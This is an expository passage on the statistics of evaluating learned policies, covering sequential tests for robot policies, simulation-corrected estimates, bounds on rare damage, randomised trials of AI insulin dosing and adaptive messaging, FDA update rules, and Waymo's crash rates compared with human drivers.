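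When two policies are compared, chance affects the measured success rates of both. Suppose their true success rates are 45% and 55%. With 20 attempts each, the worse policy will have more successes about one time in five. Even with 50 attempts each, a test with a 5% risk of a false positive will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of attempts per policy is roughly

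n = 6.18 × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀ + ζ)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates of the baseline and the new policy, and ζ is the accepted loss. The factor 6.18 comes from the 5% one-sided error and the 80% chance of detection.

| True success rates | What the test has to show | Attempts per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 75% | The new policy is better | 30 |
| 45% and 55% | The new policy is better | 306 |
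| 50% and 50% | The new policy is at most 10 points worse | 309 |
| 50% and 50% | The new policy is at most 2 points worse | 7,700 |

A few dozen attempts are therefore enough to confirm a large improvement, but too few to establish the narrow margin that a hospital or factory might want when the new policy is about as good as the old one.

### Why adding attempts breaks an ordinary test

An evaluator who gets a promising but inconclusive result after 50 attempts will want to run 50 more and test again. If the policies are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across the two tests is about 8%. An evaluator who kept adding attempts and tested after each one would eventually get a statistically significant result even if the two policies were identical.

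When Snyder and colleagues ran Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, after every simulated pair of attempts, its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. The remedy is a test that, like confidence sequences, is designed for repeated checks.

### STEP

Snyder and colleagues' own test, STEP, lets the evaluator look after each pair of attempts. The null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the baseline:

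H₀: p₁ ≤ p₀  against  H₁: p₁ > p₀

Before starting, the evaluator chooses α, the accepted chance of declaring the new policy better when it isn't, and N_max, the largest number of attempts per policy. The evaluator can conclude that the new policy is better, that the baseline is better, or, after N_max attempts per policy, that the evidence is insufficient.

The test needs only the number of attempts so far and the two success counts. A computer works out in advance which combinations justify stopping:

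1. Spread α evenly over the N_max attempts, so that the total risk allowed by attempt n is nα/N_max.
2. Calculate how likely each pair of success counts would be if both policies had the same true success rate, which is the hardest case to rule out. Repeat this for about 100 different rates.
3. Mark as many combinations as possible for stopping without exceeding the allowed risk at any of those rates.
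4. Move on to the next attempt, taking account of the runs that would already have stopped.

The same calculation with the policies swapped gives the region for declaring the baseline better. All other combinations mean "continue".

For example, with α at 5% and N_max at 50, the allowed risk after three attempts is 0.3%. Suppose the new policy has succeeded three times and the baseline has failed three times. Two equally good policies could produce this result up to 1.6% of the time, which is above the allowed risk, so the evaluator will almost always have to continue testing.

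Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to physical attempts on three tasks, with α at 5%:

| Comparison | Observed success rates | Attempts per policy | STEP's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 50 | Longer training is better, after 19 to 23 attempts |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | Performance is better with familiar objects, after 8 to 13 attempts |
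| Putting a carrot on a plate, with clutter more or less often | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| The same carrot task, with two general-purpose policies, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

The ranges come from setting N_max to 50, 200 or 500. A higher limit makes the test stop slightly later, but it allows more trials if the difference turns out to be small.

In the carrot task, the lead sometimes switched between policies as attempts accumulated. Snyder and colleagues estimated that if the observed rates were the true ones, even an ideal test designed with those rates known in advance would have to allow up to about 500 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of reaching a verdict. An undecided result therefore does not mean that the policies are equally good.

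The reported saving of up to 32% comes from simulation. In a comparison of two versions of Octo on three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 attempts per policy to reach a verdict on all three, while an existing sequential test needed 578. Nearly all of the saving came from one task, stacking cubes, in which the success rates were 0% and 3%. When Snyder and colleagues generated 400 new sequences with the same success rates, STEP needed on average 18% fewer attempts than one existing sequential test and 26% fewer than another. In the physical tasks, all the sequential tests stopped at about the same point. The large saving there was relative to the fixed plan of 50 attempts, most of which were unnecessary.

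### N-SCORE and partial credit

STEP treats a robot that drops a cup at the last moment the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, a test that accepts any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit such as the share of subtasks completed.

N-SCORE uses the same kind of imaginary bet as the confidence sequences described earlier. The evaluator starts with X = 1 and, after each pair of attempts, multiplies it by

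1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new policy and the baseline, and ξ (xi) is a stake between 0 and 1. The new policy wins the comparison if X reaches 1/α.

With α at 5%, the limit is 20. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5, and the new policy always succeeds while the baseline always fails. Each pair then multiplies X by 1.5, so X is 17.1 after seven pairs and passes the limit after eight, at 25.6. A pair in which only the baseline succeeds halves X, so one such loss raises the number of wins needed from eight to ten. If the new policy instead scores 0.75 each time against the baseline's 0.5, X grows by 12.5% per pair and passes the limit after 26 pairs.

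If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The evaluator may change ξ between pairs but has to set it before seeing the next result.

The test remains valid with a poor choice of ξ, but it can be useless. With true success rates of 45% and 55%, a fixed ξ of 0.5 is too high, because losses reduce X more than wins increase it, so X tends to shrink. The best value is about 0.2, at which X takes around 300 pairs to reach 20. N-SCORE estimates a good ξ from the scores so far.

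As with the held-out test, more than 5% of "better" verdicts can be wrong, although Snyder and colleagues word their theorem as if the 5% limited that share. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, and detects eight of them. If 5% of the other 90 also pass, about 4.5 of the 12.5 changes judged better, or 36%, will not be real improvements.

The evaluation used over 4,500 physical attempts and 2,000 simulated ones from earlier projects. One of these was *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute study that compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one, in blind, randomised trials. These are the total attempts needed for five physical and five simulated tasks from that study, counting both policies:

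| Test | Scoring | Physical attempts | Simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Either | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP | Success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, an existing betting method | Partial credit | 260 | 604 |

N-SCORE's largest reported reductions in attempts, up to 70% compared with a fixed plan and 50% compared with STEP, again come from simulation. On physical robots, the reductions were 43% and 24%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the scoring, because WSR did slightly better than N-SCORE on the physical tasks. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies from RoboArena, a shared project in which many laboratories test the same policies. It separated all four in 1,419 attempts, while WSR used 1,881 and could not separate two of them.

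Partial credit also shifts the comparison from how often each policy finishes to how far it gets on average. Suppose the baseline completes a task half the time and otherwise does nothing, while the new policy always stops 60% of the way through. The new policy has the higher average score, 0.6 against 0.5, so N-SCORE would eventually rate it higher. A factory that needs finished parts should compare success rates, even if that takes more trials.

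Comparing many policies requires still more data. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and the simplest correction gives each pair 1/21 of the accepted risk of error. AnyRank, which builds on N-SCORE, passes a pair's share of the risk to the remaining pairs once it has settled that pair. On four RoboArena policies, it needed about half as many physical attempts as the simplest correction. With seven policies and 5,106 attempts, it could only separate a group of five from the two below it. The method behind RoboArena's public leaderboard ranked all seven from the same data, but it gives no limit on the chance that the order is wrong.

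### Adding simulated attempts

Simulated attempts are cheap, but *CoRMA* (2026), a study of robotic assembly, found that high success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real robot. A method called SureSim uses a small number of real attempts to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe the steps:

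1. Draw a large random sample of situations, such as different objects in different positions, and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
2. Pick some of these situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
3. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one.
4. Add the average difference to the average simulated score, and compute a confidence interval that allows for chance error in both.

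Suppose the average score is 70% in simulation, and the real robot scores 12 points lower on average in the paired situations, so the estimate is 58%. A simulator that scored the policy 30 points too high would lead to the same estimate on average, because the paired difference would be larger. The interval therefore remains valid when the simulator is wrong.

A bad simulator can still make the interval wider. The method helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation between them above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues measured the following savings with 60 paired trials, compared with an interval from real trials alone:

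| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy (π₀), four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, without the hardest position | About −0.05 | None |

In the tomato experiment, each trial averaged five attempts with one object, so the 60 trials took 300 physical attempts. Adding 700 simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. More simulations would have helped little, because the remaining uncertainty came mostly from the paired trials.

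The experiments also departed from step 1. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but the extra simulations used objects from a different collection. If those objects were easier to pick up, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials would not correct it. SureSim protects against errors in the simulator, but it still requires a representative sample of objects.

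*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need pairs. It uses simulators only to choose the stakes in a bet like N-SCORE's, and whether the bet wins depends only on real results. The resulting interval is valid with any simulator, and a good simulator makes it narrower. Across synthetic data and tests of three physical robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. Some of the nine methods give very wide intervals, so the gain over the best of them is probably smaller.

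Both methods estimate the performance of one policy. To compare it with a baseline, an evaluator would have to compute an interval for each policy and divide the accepted risk between the two intervals.

### When test conditions differ from conditions of use

All these guarantees assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the conditions in which the robot will work. In the spill experiment, the same policy succeeded 80% of the time with a white towel and a short blue mug, but 28% of the time with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. An interval computed from trials with the familiar objects would not have been a useful guide to the policy's success rate in a kitchen with different ones.

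The 50 towel attempts per policy covered five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times, so the result is good evidence about those arrangements but weaker evidence about towels in general. A better plan is to list the objects, positions and lighting that the robot will meet and choose from them at random, as Snyder and colleagues did with the clutter in the carrot task.

Conditions can also change during a test, as joints wear or daylight fades. Snyder and colleagues randomised the order of attempts so that such changes would affect both policies equally. Their comparison still does not show how either policy will perform once the robot is more worn.

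### Rare, damaging failures

A success rate treats all failures alike. In the carrot task, an attempt counted as a failure if the arm hit the back wall or pressed too far into the table, but also if it simply left the carrot where it was. A policy could therefore succeed more often than the baseline yet cause more damage.

Counting damage separately would solve this, but a few dozen attempts reveal little about rare events. If the true rate of damage is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that gives

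p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts without damage | 95% upper bound on the damage rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a warehouse robot made 1,000 attempts a day, an evaluator who had seen 50 attempts without damage could not rule out 58 damaging failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts without damage. At the RoboDojo benchmark's pace of roughly 50 attempts an hour, that is more than three weeks of running day and night. For the same reason, driverless cars must drive many miles to provide evidence about rare crashes.

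Comparing two policies is even harder. If the baseline causes damage once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy twice, detecting the difference would take about 18,500 attempts with each. Simulations can add attempts, but SureSim's correction would again depend on the few real attempts, in which damage might never occur.

Stopping early makes rare damage easier to miss. A policy that breaks something in 2% of attempts has a 36% chance of breaking nothing in 50 attempts, and a 68% chance of breaking nothing in the 19 that STEP needed for the towel comparison. An evaluator could use some of the attempts saved to keep running the winning policy and count only damage. About 300 attempts without damage would bring the upper bound on its damage rate down to 1%.

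## Randomised trials of learned treatment policies

Hospitals can also randomly assign patients to one of two policies. This deals with hidden confounding, because patients who look grey and confused are equally likely to be in either group, even if nobody records how they look. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the policies, and calculating it doesn't require a model of the patient or the probabilities with which doctors choose treatments. One group may still get a few more of the grey and confused patients by chance, but the estimate's confidence interval allows for that.

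### The non-inferiority margin

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. The hypothesis to reject is

H₀: V(new) ≤ V(standard) − ζ

and the new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for V(new) − V(standard) lies above −ζ. A treatment that is worse by the full margin or more then passes at most 2.5% of the time. The margin plays the part of ζ, and the 2.5% resembles δ but describes repeated trials of one fixed policy.

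The sample size formula for robot trials works here too, with survival in place of success. Medical trials usually accept less error, so the factor 6.18 becomes 10.5, which gives a one-sided error of 2.5% and a 90% chance of passing. If 30% of patients die under both policies, the formula gives these numbers:

| Margin, in percentage points of mortality | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 440 |
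| 5 | 1,770 |
| 3 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 44,000 |

A trial with 440 patients per arm is affordable, but its margin would allow almost ten extra deaths per hundred patients. UK-ROX, with about 8,250 patients per arm, was large enough for a margin of roughly 2.4 extra deaths per hundred.

### Small departures from practice are hard to test

Methods like SPIBB keep the doctors' choices in situations with few records. This makes a guarantee easier to prove, but the learned policy may then differ from usual care in only a few situations, which makes a benefit harder to demonstrate in a trial. For example, if the policy differs in 10% of cases and lowers mortality by 10 percentage points in those cases, overall mortality might fall from 30% to 29%. A trial would need about 44,000 patients per arm to detect that difference.

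Harm is diluted in the same way. A policy that raises mortality by 20 percentage points in those 10% of cases raises it by only 2 points overall, which is within a 3-point margin. With 4,900 patients per arm, the policy would pass about one time in five, and that result would be correct by the trial's standard.

A better design would randomise only the patients about whom the program and the doctor disagree. The doctor writes down a plan and the program calculates its own. If the plans differ, the patient is randomly assigned to one of them. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% among these patients takes about 390 per arm. The hospital would have to screen about 7,800 patients to find them, less than a tenth of the 88,000 in the ordinary design. When treatment involves many decisions, a patient could enter the trial at the first disagreement.

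### Insulin dosing

Blood glucose responds within hours and sensors record it continuously, so a trial of insulin dosing can be informative with far fewer patients than a trial that counts deaths. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a program called RL-DITR on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It has one part that predicts a patient's glucose and another that chooses doses. The dosing part learns both from the predicted results and by imitating doctors, which keeps its doses within a range familiar to them.

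They tested it in four stages:

1. For 40 past patients, they compared its doses with those of an expert panel. The average difference was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones.
2. Experts who did not know which plan was which compared its plans with those of doctors at another hospital, and preferred the program's about 65% of the time.
3. Endocrinologists judged its advice at the bedside for 20 current patients. At the second of two reviews, they adopted 77.5% of it.
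4. Sixteen patients received five days of treatment guided by the program.

The first three stages measure what doctors think of the advice. In the fourth, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, doctors followed 90.2% of the recommendations, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. But there was no control group, and glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, since these patients had come into hospital to get it under control. With only 16 patients, the absence of severe events is also consistent with a true rate as high as 17%.

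A team with some of the same members tested iNCDSS, a separately published program, in a randomised trial of 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). In one group, the program recommended each day's insulin doses and a doctor confirmed them. In the other, three senior endocrinologists, who also co-wrote the paper, set the doses. The main outcome was the share of time over five days that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). Patients had no access to the sensor readings used to calculate this figure, and doctors did not use them to make treatment decisions.

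The non-inferiority margin was 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range with the program and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end was well above −6, so the program met the non-inferiority criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Ying and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 12 points, but the actual figure was between 16 and 17. With that much variation, a trial of two equally good policies had only about a 58% chance of passing, instead of the planned 80%, so passing took some luck. Low power makes a trial more likely to miss a good policy, but it doesn't change the 2.5% limit on the chance of passing a bad one, so it doesn't weaken the verdict.

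Neither group had a glucose reading below 40 mg/dL or a case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. With 75 patients in the program's group, the true rate of either event could still be about 4%. The trial excluded patients with infections or severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and took place in specialist wards. It is good evidence that a learned dosing policy can match specialists for a few days in fairly stable patients.

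Other trials have had similar results. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) found that learning-based advice on mealtime insulin was non-inferior to doctors' best care in type 2 diabetes. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises a 2020 trial in type 1 diabetes, in which time in range was 50.2% with a program's adjustments and 51.6% with doctors'.

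There are still few randomised trials of learned treatment policies. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) covers the literature up to July 2026 but includes only seven randomised trials, one of them with six patients. The trials showed no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or other serious events, but they were too small and short to provide much evidence about rare ones.

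### Text messages that adapt to the patient

A badly chosen text message does little harm, so a program can learn by trial and error on real patients. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 people with diabetes to daily messages or none. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients opened them, and the program used these records to learn which kinds of message, such as reminders, encouragement or feedback on the past week, worked for which patients.

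Over six months, patients who got messages took 74.3% of their medication, compared with 67.7% in the control group. A simple interval around this 6.6-point difference runs from about −9 to 22. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start raised the estimate to 13.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1. Adjustment is legitimate, but the evidence of a benefit is fragile because the interval excludes zero only after adjustment.

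The trial also can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of being texted every day. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes DIAMANTE, a trial better designed to do this, which encouraged people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. One group received a weekly question about mood, another received randomly chosen daily messages, and a third received daily messages chosen by a learning program. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of learning.

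REINFORCE also differs from the insulin trials in that its program kept changing its policy throughout, so the trial tested a learning method. It tested only one run of that method, because all 29 patients in the message group shared one program. A misleading chance result early in the trial could therefore have affected many of them.

### What a study without a control group can establish

CURATE.AI recommends chemotherapy doses using only the patient's own past doses and tumour markers, substances in the blood that can indicate how a cancer is responding. The protocol *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* describes a pilot study of patients with advanced solid tumours in which CURATE.AI guided every patient's doses. NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* reports that doctors accepted 97.2% of the recommended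 doses, and that some patients' doses were about 20% lower on average.

These figures show that the program can fit into a cancer clinic and that doctors there were willing to follow it, but the acceptance rate may not be as high at other clinics. Clinical Research News' *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (2025) reports that the three doctors involved had helped choose the program's data and dose limits, which may partly explain why they agreed with it so often.

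The study can't show whether the lower doses were good for patients. They might have reduced side effects or let tumours grow faster, and only a comparison with similar patients on standard doses could settle the question. The protocol describes the pilot as preparation for a trial that would make this comparison. The pilot's data on effectiveness and side effects would help set that trial's sample size.

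### The vasopressin trials

The Bottom Line notes that two well-known randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. These trials didn't test when to start the drug, so they don't contradict the retrospective OVISS finding about timing.

VASST (2008) gave 778 patients with septic shock either low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. According to NEJM Clinician, patients started the trial drug an average of 11.9 hours after they qualified for the trial. VANISH (2016) compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine, with kidney failure as the main outcome.

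Two newer trials do vary the starting time. VASSPR has 2,050 patients and, according to the University of Aberdeen, compares a lower with a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists the lower threshold as a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the completion date for the main outcome as July 2026. CASPER-Pilot, at the Cleveland Clinic, was still recruiting in March 2026 (Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*).

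| Trial | What chance decides | Why it does not test the OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| VASST | Vasopressin or more norepinephrine | It compared drugs, not starting times, and vasopressin began late |
| VANISH | Early vasopressin or norepinephrine | It also compared drugs, and did not choose the starting hour from each patient's changing condition |
| VASSPR | A lower or higher threshold for adding vasopressin | Each threshold depends only on the dose of other vasopressors, while the learned rule uses more information |
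| CASPER-Pilot | An early or usual start | Its main aim is to check that software can create two groups with different starting times |

A drug with no average benefit could still help if doctors started it at the right time in the right patients. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* says that no randomised trial has identified the best way to decide when to start vasopressin.

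A trial of the OVISS rule would need roughly 2,400 patients per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to about 26%. That is the fall expected if mortality is 30% under usual care and the rule multiplies the odds of death by 0.81, as estimated from the records. VASST had fewer than 400 patients per arm and therefore a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so it could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

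### Stopping rules and staged introduction

A harmful learned policy can hurt patients in the trial before anyone detects the harm, so an independent committee usually examines the results partway through and can stop the trial. As with the sequential tests for robots, testing the results repeatedly requires a stricter threshold. Five tests at the ordinary 2.5% threshold would raise the risk of a false positive to about 7%. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, sets a very strict threshold for early tests and relaxes it to nearly the ordinary one by the last.

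In a trial with 4,900 patients per arm and one interim analysis at the halfway point, this rule would stop the trial if mortality under the new policy were at least about 3.7 percentage points higher than under usual care. A policy that raised mortality by 10 points would almost certainly trigger the rule, but by then about 245 more patients would have died than under usual care. Committees often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and check earlier, but it is still better to find a serious fault before a large trial.

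Hospitals can find many faults before a trial by introducing the policy in stages. In a shadow deployment, the policy runs on live patient data but its advice does not affect care. This reveals missing measurements and delays, and shows how often the policy disagrees with doctors, which the hospital needs to know to plan a trial. It can't show how patients would do if doctors followed the advice. The next stage is to use the advice with a small group of closely watched patients, as in the last test of RL-DITR.

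The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar range of evidence for medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper describes evidence ranging from tests on past records, through shadow deployment and clinician review, to a prospective or randomised study where the risk warrants one. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency.

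### What clinician override does to the result

In the insulin trials, doctors could reject any dose. This protects patients, but it means each trial tests the program and the doctor together. Ying and colleagues report that doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the result mostly reflects the program's own doses. The eight rejected doses could still matter, because if each was for a different patient and would have caused severe hypoglycaemia, the program alone would have harmed 11% of its group. That is very unlikely, but the trial can't rule it out, and a hospital that later removed the doctor's check would be using an untested policy.

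Frequent overrides make a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If doctors replaced every recommendation with their own choice, both groups would receive the same care, and even a dangerous program would probably pass a trial of adequate size. Overrides also make benefits harder to detect. In the earlier example with a 1-point gain, doctors who rejected half of the program's departures from practice would reduce the gain to half a point, and the trial would need about 176,000 patients per arm instead of 44,000.

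A high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret if the program mostly recommends what the doctor would have done anyway. RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by about 1.1 units on average in its main test records. A more useful measure would be how often doctors accept advice that differs from a plan they wrote down before seeing it.

### When a manufacturer updates the policy

Retraining a program on new data produces a new policy that the original trial did not test. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can make a change without a new application if it is part of a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised.

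The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The December 2024 version adds that the manufacturer should set in advance the criteria for accepting an update. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. These recommendations apply both to updates that people make and to software that keeps learning automatically, but they are not legally binding.

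This resembles the held-out test of Thomas and colleagues, with the acceptance criteria in place of a minimum value. The guidance does not set a common margin or failure probability, so each manufacturer proposes its own criteria for the FDA to review. It also does not call for a new randomised trial with every update. A new set of labelled images may be a fair test of a program that interprets scans, but testing a treatment policy on new records does not solve the problems of hidden confounding and poor overlap.

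US law partly guards against small losses building up over successive versions. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan. A manufacturer could likewise compare each of its own updates with the version that went through the trial.

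Some programs that advise doctors may avoid these rules. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on decision-support software. According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*, software that gives a clinician a single recommendation can now avoid review if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other legal criteria. One of those criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, is that the software must not process signals from diagnostic devices, so a program that reads glucose meters directly would probably still count as a medical device. If a program avoids review, the hospital has to decide whether each new version needs another trial.

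## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the largest comparison so far between a partly learned policy and the baseline it replaces, human driving. The usual measure of performance is crashes per million miles. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

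### How many miles a comparison needs

In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This figure comes from the rule of three, which gives (3 / 1.09) × 100 million miles.

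The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
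| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Comparing injury rates takes less driving than comparing death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. The last column shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, allowing for crashes during the test. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. For example, if the cars are really 20% better and the test accepts a death rate up to 10% above the human one, the number of miles needed falls from 11 billion to about 5 billion.

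Kalra and Paddock concluded in "Driving to Safety" (2016) that test driving could not establish safety before release, since 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Waymo collected most of its miles after opening its service to the public, so passengers and other road users faced the risk while it gathered the evidence.

### Waymo's record

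Waymo publishes the number of crashes its cars have had and the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from these figures. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
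|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The estimate in the last row is the least certain. Waymo takes these cases from police reports, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two additional serious crashes would lower the estimate from 95% to 91%.

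Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 82% too, they would need to drive roughly 400 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement on that rate. For now, the company also relies on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

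The improvement is greatest in crashes that a driver can usually prevent. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, and the reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88. These crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

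The size of the reduction also depends on the human baseline. Waymo's injury crash rates were fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86). But the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reductions were 90% and 65%.

### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Three adjustments or choices greatly affect the result.

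Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drove there. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of one fleet's expansion in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the human crash rate in the areas where they drove was over 30% above the average. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

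Driverless operators must report every crash with an alleged injury, but an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported figure for human drivers by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury figures are not corrected this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

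The human benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone, and cars of all ages. Waymo's cars are newer than average, which might explain part of the safety gap. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, suggests that the effect of newer cars is small. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models.

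Analysts also have to compare rates of crashed vehicles rather than rates of crashes. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate of crashed vehicles is 3.3 per million miles. A fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look over 70% worse.

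### Independent checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with unreported crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' self-driving cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

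Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the latter difference could be due to chance.

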